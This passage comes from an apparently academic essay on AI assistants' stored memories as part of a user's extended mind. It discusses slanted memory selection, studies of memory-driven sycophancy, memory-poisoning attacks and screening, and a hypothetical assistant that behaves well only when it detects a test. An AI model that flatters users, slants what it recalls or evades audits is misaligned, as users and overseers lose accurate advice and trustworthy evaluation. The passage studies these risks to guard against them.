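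The jump to 89% depends on several assumptions. The remarks must be independent, given the right answer. If all four remarks for leaving came from one bad week with her manager, they might be no stronger evidence than a single remark, and the one remark against leaving would then bring the probability back to 50%. The user must also have no other evidence in mind, combine the remarks correctly, and treat the five as if they were everything she had said, or at least a fair sample.

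She could avoid the error without distrusting any of the records, but she would need to know how the software chose them, and the records don't contain that information. If she knew that it always looked for four remarks in favour and one against, seeing them would tell her almost nothing, because it could have found four against just as easily.

A recruitment firm might have paid for the slant in this example, but the slant could also arise without anyone intending it. If a user types "Should I finally quit?", a search by similarity might return mostly complaints because they match the mood of her question. That would be a defect in the search. It would become misalignment if, say, the provider had tested several kinds of search and kept this one because users who felt confirmed came back more often.

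### A component compared with an adviser

People have long dealt with advisers who serve interests other than their clients'. A financial adviser who earns commission on certain funds, for example, can mislead a client without lying. For some purposes, a misaligned assistant is a new version of such an adviser.

A misaligned human adviser is easier to detect, though. The client can ask how he earns his money and take the same question to a rival. The user can also ask a second assistant, but it doesn't have her records and can't tell her which remarks the first one passed over. The list of sources under an answer helps only partly, since OpenAI says it may be incomplete. Researchers can test an assistant more thoroughly than she can by asking the same software the same question a thousand times while varying what is in its memory, which would be impractical with a human adviser.

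A client also knows that her adviser's opinion is his, and can weigh it accordingly. When an assistant reminds its user that she dreads Mondays, she recognises her own words, but the assistant chose that remark over the one about her team.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of real conversations with Claude, provides some evidence on whether AI output feels like one's own. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent personal messages that the AI had drafted or coached, and many regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, people had adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that the AI had confirmed, and most went on believing them. People may therefore disown an action that AI influenced but still regard a belief it influenced as their own. However, both groups are small, and the conversations would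 not show whether someone had quietly changed their mind.

The third difference is that an assistant is harder to leave than an adviser. A client who dismisses her adviser still remembers her own affairs, but a user who gives up her assistant loses whatever she stopped remembering because the assistant had it, as Lu and colleagues' students found when they lost the list they were counting on. Even if she discovers that the assistant's memory is slanted, she might reasonably decide that it is better than none. The provider can therefore slant its help more than an adviser could without losing her. Exporting the records makes leaving easier, but if they include a one-sided summary of her written by software, she takes the slant with her to the next assistant.

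An assistant can depart from its user's wishes without being at fault. Gabriel and colleagues argue that assistants must answer to the competing claims of users, developers and society. An assistant is right to refuse to help a man track down his former wife, even though the refusal serves an end he doesn't share. Because it refuses openly, he knows it won't help him. Pretending to help while giving him worse information would be much harder to justify, and doing so for money would be harder still.

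### Stores that other people can reach

The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a version of this worry about Otto's notebook. Other people can get at an external store, and some of them may have reasons to deceive its owner. Sterelny argued that such a store therefore calls for vigilance, much as the things people see and hear do, whereas a person can trust her own memory without such vigilance because nobody else can write in it directly. This creates a dilemma for the extended mind, because Otto must either guard against interference, which stops the notebook from working like memory, or trust the notebook and risk being deceived.

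The contrast is a little too sharp, because a leading question can distort a witness's memory without anyone touching her brain. But the interviewer has to get past her perception and judgment first. Someone with write access to an assistant's memory can change an entry before the user has any chance to question it, and a user who trusts the store may not question the entry even when it comes up.

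Sterelny still thought that extended minds were possible as a special case. According to Greenwood's *Is mind extended or scaffolded?* (2015), he treats them as a small part of a much larger range of outside supports for thinking, limited to resources that are highly reliable and meet other conditions. He was also not very worried about tampering with public resources. Maps of an underground railway hang in every station and carriage, so a saboteur would have to change a great many of them to misdirect one passenger. Somebody who published a malicious phrasebook couldn't know who would use it, or when, and would gain nothing. Sterelny thought the serious danger was mostly in high-stakes dealings between two people, such as an enemy altering Otto's notebook.

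Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, reply that some outside supports are hostile by design. They define cognitive scaffolding as external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task. Scaffolding is benign when it serves the interests of the person doing the task, and hostile when it undermines her interests and serves somebody else's. A badly designed calendar that wastes her time is not hostile, because nobody benefits. Their definition doesn't depend on where the mind ends, so a supporter of the embedded view can use it too.

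The main example is the slot machine. On an old mechanical machine, players could roughly judge the odds by watching the reels, so the reels were a reliable aid to reasoning. Modern machines determine the outcome electronically and then stop the reels to match. A 1984 patent describes a way to make players' chances look better than they are. Designers can also make a winning symbol stop just above or below the line more often than it would on a fair reel. These near misses seem to keep people playing, though researchers disagree about the effect. Some machines have let players stop the reels themselves, which affects only how long they play.

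The casino exploits the player's sensible habit of judging a machine by its visible parts. Timms and Spurrett say more generally that creatures able to benefit from outside support may be open to exploitation for that reason. A player who comes for fun and expects to lose a little still has to decide when to stop, and the machine is hostile with respect to that decision even if she enjoys the evening. An assistant could likewise work very well as a person's memory for birthdays but be hostile as a memory for purchases.

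Sterelny's reasons not to worry do not apply to the casino, because it controls the whole environment, can track individual players and will exploit anyone who walks in. Timms and Spurrett extend this argument to phones, which people carry with them and which report what their users do. Assistant memory is even less like the railway map. It exists for one person, no other user reads a copy that might reveal a change, and the provider knows exactly whom it is addressing.

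The comparison with a casino is limited, because a casino makes its money from players' losses, whereas an assistant's provider mostly earns more when people find the product useful. Users can also switch to a rival if they notice a problem. Assistants make hostile scaffolding easy to create, but whether it occurs is an empirical question. Work on the subject has since grown, and *Scaffolding Bad* (Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton, 2025) introduces a collection of papers on how outside supports can harm thinking and feeling.

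### Does memory make assistants more sycophantic?

The clearest evidence of a systematic slant comes from research on sycophancy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The team then condensed each student's chats into a memory profile and asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, taken from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

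Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT-4.1 Mini 73%. The profiles raised these rates by 45, 33 and 16 percentage points, respectively. They made no significant difference for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, or for Llama 4 Scout, although Llama became more sycophantic when it had the original chats.

For the three models that changed most, the original chats raised the rate by only 12, 2 and 4 points, so information about the user was not the main problem. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the profile's contents. If they are right, a provider could cause or prevent a good deal of sycophancy by changing the instruction, without editing any stored records.

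Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, studied what happens when software turns a conversation into memories. They generated artificial chats in which a user voices a misconception, fed the chats to three commercial memory systems, and later asked five models a related question. They used 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on moral dilemmas. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly on its own switched to the answer that fit the user's misconception.

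GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions when it could see the whole chat. When it was given memories extracted from the same chat, the rate was 41.2%, 34.3% or 18.1%, depending on the memory system. Every model became more sycophantic with memory. Bensal and colleagues trace most of the effect to extraction, which tended to save the user's mistaken remark and drop the assistant's correction. As with the ten remarks about a job, each saved snippet may accurately record what the user said.

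In one system, Mem0, the assistant's objections at the time made almost no difference. The rate on moral questions was 43.7% after a supportive assistant and 42.1% after a critical one. It fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. So the user could correct such a memory, but only by saying explicitly that she had changed her mind. When the user had been right, the memories also helped models that had been wrong, correcting them on 72–87% of moral questions.

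The moral figures can be read more charitably. The right answer was the one that a crowd of people strongly agreed on, while the user had stated a different norm, so a model that later follows her norm might be respecting her values rather than flattering her. This reading doesn't apply to science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate showed a small but real increase, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

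The most alarming failure rate comes from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models sets of stored facts about a user, ten on average, followed by a question whose answer shouldn't depend on them. On the 200 cases testing sycophancy, the median model failed 97% of the time. But the team had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and had checked them on further models before including them, so the figure shows that the weakness is widespread but not how often an ordinary user runs into it. On another 200 cases, which tested whether facts from one part of a user's life leaked into unrelated answers, the median failure rate was 53%.

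### From a model's answers to a person's beliefs

These three studies measured what models wrote, not whether people believed the advice or acted on it, so evidence about belief has to come from other sources.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people answered a social media post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set up the assistant to argue for one side, and it influenced people's views as well as their posts. Its suggestions appeared in the middle of the writer's own sentences, which is close to what distinguishes a component of the mind from an adviser.

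People also shift towards the position of text that they only read. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on disputed issues, with or without an AI summary that favoured one side. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its position than those who saw none. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no such difference to intentions or policy support. Placement is also a form of selection, since it determines what the reader sees first.

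Repeated use of a biased system can bias people's own judgment. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at 300 arrays of twelve faces and said whether each array was more sad or more happy. After each answer, they saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They did so 33% of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs and almost never when it matched. Over the session, their own judgments became more biased. Judging faces is very different from deciding about a job, but the result suggests that a person may keep a component's bias even when they aren't using it.

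Effects outside the laboratory are harder to measure. Sharma and colleagues had language models classify 1.5 million conversations that people held with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for the potential to disempower the user, meaning a risk that she would come to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really hers, or act against her values. The potential for severe distortion of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of them. In 0.048%, they found signs that distortion had occurred. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment.

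The rates are low, and most people who use an assistant to fix code or plan dinner have little to fear. The way the distortions arose is more worrying. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which the AI confirmed a user's suspicion and she built on the confirmation. The AI rarely invented facts. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. If developers train on such ratings, they push the model towards winning the user's immediate approval, which may not serve her longer-term ends.

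Sharma and colleagues also found that these conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they can't tell why, since the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. They could only examine one conversation at a time, so their figures don't measure effects that build up over months of use.

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) examines beliefs that a person and a chatbot sustain together. She draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can be spread over people and their tools, to argue that inaccurate beliefs, distorted memories and delusions can emerge from the exchange itself. The University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us* describes the danger as false beliefs that the AI affirms and builds on. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* includes the case of a man who plotted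 to kill Queen Elizabeth II with the encouragement of Sarai, his chatbot "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika.

Otto's notebook could also hold a delusion if he wrote one down, but it couldn't agree with him. Osler's point explains why a sycophantic memory is worse than an inaccurate one. It gives the user's own opinion back to her as what looks like a second opinion. However, Osler's argument rests on cases, which can't show how many of the people in them would have become deluded anyway, since someone who already believes in a conspiracy may look for a listener who won't argue.

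The table sets out what each study can tell us about memory.

| Study | Did it involve lasting memory? | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Yes, in profiles made from real chats | Models' advice |
| Bensal and colleagues | Yes, in commercial systems with invented users | Models' answers |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Yes, in stored facts about invented users | Models' answers |
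| *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* | No | People's posts and views |
| *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* | No | People's attitudes |
| *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* | No | People's judgments of faces |
| Sharma and colleagues | Not measured, since they saw single conversations | Signs of distortion in real use |
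| Osler | Not measured | Individual cases |

None of these studies gave people an assistant with lasting memory and tracked what they came to believe. The studies of lasting memory tested models rather than people, and the experiments on people's beliefs used assistants without it. Taken together, the results still make it reasonable to expect that a memory which makes an assistant more agreeable also makes its user more sure of herself.

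### Advertising that draws on memory

Sycophancy can develop without anyone wanting it, but with advertising a company openly uses what it knows about a person for somebody else's benefit. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that it matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats, among other things. It also says that it labels the advertisements and keeps them visually separate, and that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

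Users have some control. OpenAI shows a settings page with one switch for personalised advertisements and another for the use of past chats and memory. Users who turn personalisation off still see advertisements, but these depend only on the current conversation. According to OpenAI's help page, only the Free and Go plans have these controls, and personalised advertisements won't be offered in the European Economic Area or Switzerland at first. Practice seems to vary. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes free users whose advertisements depend on their latest question, rough location and device, but not yet on what ChatGPT remembers.

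On OpenAI's description, the software that picks the advertisement is not a misaligned component of anyone's mind, although it selects from a user's records to serve an advertiser. Few people accept an advertisement as they would their own memory, in large part because it is labelled, so it fails the condition of automatic endorsement.

The system selects from the same records twice, once for the answer and once for the advertisement, and the user's protection depends on keeping the two selections separate. She can see two boxes on the screen but not whether anything passes between the processes that fill them, so she has to take the company's word that nothing does. Nothing in these sources suggests that OpenAI breaks its word. If a provider did let advertisers influence which of her remarks came up in the answer, she would get a reminder in her own words, with no label marking it as advertising,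 and all the conditions for extended cognition could still be met.

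## How such a component could be checked and kept trustworthy

A user and her provider can both take precautions against error, tampering and misalignment, but few precautions help with all three. A check that catches a wrong address, for example, won't correct a one-sided choice of reminders. Some precautions would also weaken the user's automatic endorsement of what the assistant tells her, and the case for counting the assistant as part of her mind depends on that endorsement.

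### When checking is worth the trouble

A user doesn't have to check everything in her assistant's memory. Suppose 2% of the addresses in it are wrong, and she would lose an hour by going to a wrong one. Checking an address first saves her 72 seconds on average (2% of an hour), so it is worth doing if it takes less time than that. By the same reasoning, she can accept most entries about small matters without checking them.

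Selective checking can catch a wrong entry whether the software or an outsider caused the mistake, but the user has to keep doing it. *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?* (Wilson, Goodge and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an AI guided people through tasks such as using a new coffee machine, they remembered the process better if it prompted them than if they passively followed instructions. But it also reports that users of Memoro, an experimental memory assistant, preferred a version that offered information without waiting for a question. So people may well choose the design that gives them the least reason to think.

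She also needs some knowledge of her own to check against. Klein and Klein (2025), in *The extended hollowed mind*, warn of a "hollowed mind", a state of dependency in which people skip the effort that builds knowledge because an AI always has an answer. They cite brain-scan studies of reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. A region that detects conflict became more active even when people gave the wrong answer, so their brains had apparently registered a problem they didn't act on. Klein and Klein infer that a fluent AI answer may produce a weaker conflict signal, and that someone who knows little about the subject can't make much use of the signal anyway.

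They base this on earlier research, not on a trial with AI assistants. But it fits what Risko and colleagues found with students, who spent longer on a word added to the middle of their list but still accepted it.

Klein and Klein accept that relying on a device to retrieve facts is often a reasonable trade-off, and worry more about relying on it to reason. So a user might let her assistant remember which camera she owns but make sure she remembers her allergies and her reasons for major decisions herself. She would lose very little convenience. This wouldn't protect her if the assistant made a slanted selection from remarks she has forgotten, since she depends on it for those.

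### How many entries would she have to check?

Another possibility is to check entries at random. Suppose somebody has altered a share *p* of a large store, and the user recognises an altered entry whenever she sees one. The chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1% of the entries are altered, 20 checks have a 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%, chance of finding at least one. For *n* checks to have a 95% chance, 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> must be no more than 0.05. So *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1, which means she needs 299 checks.

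| Share of entries altered | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

These figures are optimistic, because people often fail to recognise altered entries. If she recognised only half of them, she would need 598 checks in the 1% case. Also, an attacker who wanted to mislead her about one appointment would alter one entry, not 1% of the store.

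Small stores are much easier to check. The 65 users with saved memories in Dash and colleagues' data had about 32 entries each, which a person could read in a few minutes. For a larger store, she could export a copy every month and use a simple program to list what changed since the last one. This would find every change in the exported text, but not entries that were wrong from the start. A summary that the software keeps rewriting would also produce many harmless differences. Neither method interferes with her everyday use of the assistant, because she checks at a separate time.

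Spot checks can't reveal slanted selection, however many she makes. In the example of the ten remarks about a job, every record was genuine, so *p* is 0 and the formula gives 0 for any *n*. The fault lies in which remarks come up together, and she can't see that by examining them one at a time.

### A comparison that would reveal a slant

To find a slant, a tester has to change only the suspected interest. Suppose she suspects that an assistant favours one of two train companies, A and B. She creates accounts for two invented users. The first has made five complaints about A and five about B, and the second has made the same complaints with the companies' names exchanged. She then asks both accounts which company to travel with, and repeats this with many other sets of complaints. If the software selects complaints by the problems reported, the results for the two accounts should be the same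 except for the exchanged names. If a complaint about a dirty carriage comes up less often when it concerns A, the company's name is affecting the selection.

That would show a slant, but not that anyone intended it. For instance, the training data might have included more about one company without anybody having paid for that.

A researcher could manage the number of tests needed. If the software drew five of the ten complaints at random, an average of 2.5 would concern each company, with a standard deviation of about 0.83. If the slant shifts the average to 3 for one company and 2 for the other, she would need about 22 independent sets of complaints for an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Real software selects by relevance, so the number would differ. But a user who makes two or three big decisions a year would take a long time to collect that much evidence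 about her own assistant.

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) already uses similar controlled comparisons. Its tests keep the model, questions and scoring fixed while changing the memory system. One version has no memory, so comparing the others with it shows what memory contributes. On LongMemEval, for example, the model answered 7% of questions correctly without memory and between 51% and 73% with it. HEAMS doesn't test whether memory favours a sponsor, but a tester could compare advice in the same way, with memory turned off, with the memories the software selects, and with the whole memory store shown to the model.

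A user can make a rough comparison herself by reversing her question. Before she resigns, for example, she can ask the assistant for everything she has ever said in favour of staying. This takes a minute, and she needs to do it only for important decisions. The answer may be incomplete, so it would be sensible to look at the stored entries as well. When Goel and colleagues asked systems what they had stored on a topic, scores for the accuracy and completeness of the answers ranged from 66% to 84%. They tested research and open-source systems, so ChatGPT or Claude might do better or worse.

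### Making the assistant noticeable again

An assistant could show which memories it used for an answer and where they came from, without the user having to ask. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* reports that in January 2026 ChatGPT began showing Plus and Pro subscribers the past chats it used as sources for an answer. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of an AI companion, recommends linking to sources in this way and separating what users said from what the system inferred from it.

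That separation would be especially useful for inferred traits. A user may let "User likes Nirvana" pass, but she is more likely to correct it if it is labeled as the software's guess based on a request for similar bands. Such labels help with source monitoring, the psychological term for remembering and judging where information came from. Gutoreva and colleagues regard source monitoring as closely tied to a person's ability to think for herself. A label could also expose a planted appointment by showing that it came from a stranger's email.

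Listing the memories behind an answer helps less against slanted selection, because the list leaves out the memories that the software passed over. A line such as "5 of 10 related remarks used", with a link to the rest, would show the user much more. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study about disability and AI assistants, five participants wanted a visible record of what the assistant keeps or of where its answers come from. But their preference isn't evidence that people catch more mistakes when they have such a record.

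In *The reappearing tool* (2018), the philosopher Michael Wheeler gives a more general reason for making assistants noticeable. A skilled carpenter doesn't think about her hammer while she uses it, and designers often try to make software just as easy to ignore. Wheeler argues that this is risky for devices with AI, because a trained network may classify things differently from its user. For example, researchers have altered pictures of cars so slightly that people saw no change, but a network that had recognised the originals no longer classed the altered pictures as cars. If a user doesn't notice the device, its odd classifications can guide what she does before she has a chance to object. If the device is part of her mind, they may also count among her own unconscious beliefs, and other people might hold her responsible for them.

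Wheeler therefore wants smart tools to attract attention at times without getting in the way. He compares them to music that invites listening, unlike the background music that companies once piped into workplaces to keep staff productive. Some philosophers hold that a tool can be part of the mind only while its user doesn't notice it. Wheeler points out that his advice, if they are right, amounts to designing for an embedded mind instead of an extended one. In *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, Smart, Andrada and Clowes deny that a resource must go unnoticed to be part of the mind.

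The condition of automatic endorsement doesn't require it either. Wheeler's example of a noticeable tool is a road sign. A driver on her way to Edinburgh Castle sees the sign, understands it and turns right, usually without checking whether it is correct. A label on a memory could work the same way. A user would notice that the dentist's address came from a chat in March and accept it at once, stopping only if the label looked wrong.

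Wheeler's *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines* offers some evidence for this middle way. It describes a device that clips onto a shopping trolley. Its lights show how far a product has travelled, and a small face shows how the shopper's choices compare with other people's. Shoppers said that it didn't disturb them, although it slowed them down. They compared more products when the face was neutral or unhappy than when it was happy. An assistant could likewise save its more visible labels for entries that it inferred, recently changed or took from somebody else. A shopping device is very different from a personal memory, though, and shoppers who used it for years might stop looking at the face.

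### Approval before saving

An assistant could also ask the user before it saves anything. This would help against bad guesses and planted entries, and it would bring the store closer to the condition of past endorsement, since the user would have accepted each entry. She would be interrupted only when an entry is saved, so she could still retrieve it later without stopping to review it.

The main problem is the number of requests. Approving 32 separate facts would take little effort, but a summary that the software rewrites in the background might need approval every day. Many people would probably click "yes" without reading, as they do with cookie notices. One participant in the disability study thought that controls over what carries over between sessions would "probably be overwhelming", but also wanted a way to make the assistant forget health symptoms. Goel and colleagues list approval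 before saving as a desirable feature, but HEAMS has no test for it yet.

Standing rules about what an assistant may remember would require less of people. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted the information into 15 categories. They then built FENCE, a program that lets users choose categories in advance and keeps conversations in those categories out of memory. Fifteen people tried both FENCE and ordinary memory controls. Twelve found it easier with FENCE to understand what the system would remember and why, and ten trusted it more, but FENCE did not reliably reduce their mental effort.

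In the same study, only three of the 15 participants found the page for managing memories, while seven asked the chatbot to forget. In HEAMS, such requests mostly failed. The best system erased 47% of the facts that users asked it to forget, another erased 19%, and the rest erased none. No system carried out more than 4% of requests to change a fact. Some systems had no means of acting on such requests in everyday language, and the test setup hid at least one system's delete function. Still, a user who asks her assistant to forget something should check whether it has.

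Rules also produce errors. On test messages, FENCE's model caught 82% of the disclosures that fell into a category, and about a third of its alarms were false. FENCE also excludes a whole conversation at a time. One participant pointed out that they could lose months of useful context because of a single sensitive remark, and that a novelist might want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past.

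Automatic screening has better evidence behind it than user approval as a defense against planted entries. Goel and colleagues ran 360 attacks on their own memory system. Without screening, 60% of the attacks influenced the system's answers. When a language model screened entries both before they were saved and before they were used, 11% did. Screening doesn't interrupt the user, because she has nothing to do. But it makes her depend on one more process that she can't see, and someone has to decide what it blocks.

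### Should maintainability be a condition?

Most of these safeguards leave Clark and Chalmers's conditions unchanged, but Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, would add a condition of maintainability. He observes that a resource may meet the existing conditions when a person first adopts it and fail them later. Under his condition, the person must keep evaluating whether the resource should remain part of the system. If it shouldn't, it must be removed, and its makers must have built in a way to switch it off.

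The proposal suits assistants because, unlike Otto's notebook, they change after users come to trust them. Oliveira argues for the condition but does not test it experimentally.

Constant evaluation can coexist with automatic endorsement, provided the user doesn't deliberately check each thing the assistant recalls. She could accept what it recalls from day to day and reconsider the assistant itself every few months, just as people trust their glasses all year and still have their eyes tested.

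A more serious difficulty is that a misaligned component can meet all the existing conditions Oliveira asks her to keep applying, which are availability, reliance and trust. She would also have to ask whose ends the component serves, and by then the assistant may have influenced her standards. Oliveira himself cites research suggesting that music recommendations can shift people's tastes even though nobody wrote the software to do so.

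The condition is also hard to reconcile with the parity principle, since Inga can't remove her own memory when it fails. Maintainability works better as advice about which assistants to rely on than as a test of what belongs to a mind. Even as advice, it helps only if she can do without the information the assistant stores for her.

### What providers could owe their users

Lawyers and trustees owe their clients loyalty, so they may not use their position to serve themselves or a third party at the client's expense. A similar duty for providers would address slanted selection directly, because it concerns whose interests the selection serves. It would have to let the assistant openly refuse some requests, such as a man's request for help tracking down his former wife. The user would not have to do anything, and she could go on relying on the assistant with better reason than before. The case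 for this duty relies on analogy, and some lawyers and trustees cheat their clients despite the duty.

Keeping memory apart from advertising is a narrower and more testable obligation. A provider could give the software that selects memories for answers no access to information about advertisers. HEAMS offers some evidence that a separate control can restrict how a system uses stored information. Goel and colleagues added a rule that released sensitive memories only when a task clearly needed them. The share of tasks in which the model disclosed something it shouldn't have fell from 58% to 32%, while the share of helpful answers fell from 75% to 70%. That test concerned privacy, and a control against commercial influence would need its own test.

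Notifying users of changes would help most with conversions and silent corrections. The notices should cover changes in how the software selects memories as well as changes to the records, since a new ranking method can alter the advice a user gets without changing any entry. An occasional message about changes that affect her would hardly interrupt her, but she would soon stop reading notices about every small update.

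Data-protection law already gives users some rights over the records. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that saved memories usually sit in a searchable store, so duties of access, correction and deletion are easier to apply to them than to a model's trained parameters. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and up to date, and gives people a right to have errors corrected. California's privacy law also gives consumers a right to have errors corrected, and treats inferences used to profile them as personal information.

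These rights can cover guesses as well as facts. In an example from Loomba and Leong, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the software infers that the user is no longer allergic. She could demand a correction if she found out, and Article 15 of the GDPR helps her find out by giving her a right to a copy of her data.

Her right to transfer data is more limited. Article 20 lets her transfer data to another company if she "provided" it and the first company processes it automatically on the basis of her consent or a contract. European regulators have read "provided" as covering data that a service observes about her but not data that it infers. She could therefore take her chats but perhaps not the software-generated summary of them, though losing a one-sided summary might be an advantage.

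The law does much less about what the assistant chooses to show her. If its reminders are one-sided but accurate, she has nothing to correct. Article 21 lets her object to the use of her data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. But if a payment had influenced an ordinary answer, she would have to discover that before she could object.

### Can anyone verify that a provider keeps its word?

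Duties of this kind are hard to verify from outside. The selection software is private, each user's answers depend on her own records, and a provider could program its assistant to behave well whenever the assistant detected a test. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

Deletion is hard to verify. Some of Xu and colleagues' participants tested it by asking the chatbot what it still remembered. This can reveal a failed deletion but can't confirm a successful one, because an assistant can keep a fact without repeating it. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, built an experimental memory for the language model Gemma 3 that recorded which stored data belonged to each exchange, so that an auditor could check their removal. The model then disclosed fewer deleted answers than when it was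 only told to forget them. However, a more searching test could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange, possibly because the exchange had already influenced the remaining data. In an ordinary assistant, a user might delete the entry about her fear of failure, but a summary written before the deletion might still include her preference for safe options.

Outside researchers can still run the train-company test on accounts that look like those of ordinary users, and Volkswagen's deception came to light partly because researchers measured its cars on the road. An auditor with access to the provider's systems could go further by changing which company pays for advertising, keeping the records and the question the same, and checking whether the same memories come up. The provider would also have to log what its software selected and passed over, and those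 logs would be another sensitive record about each user to protect.
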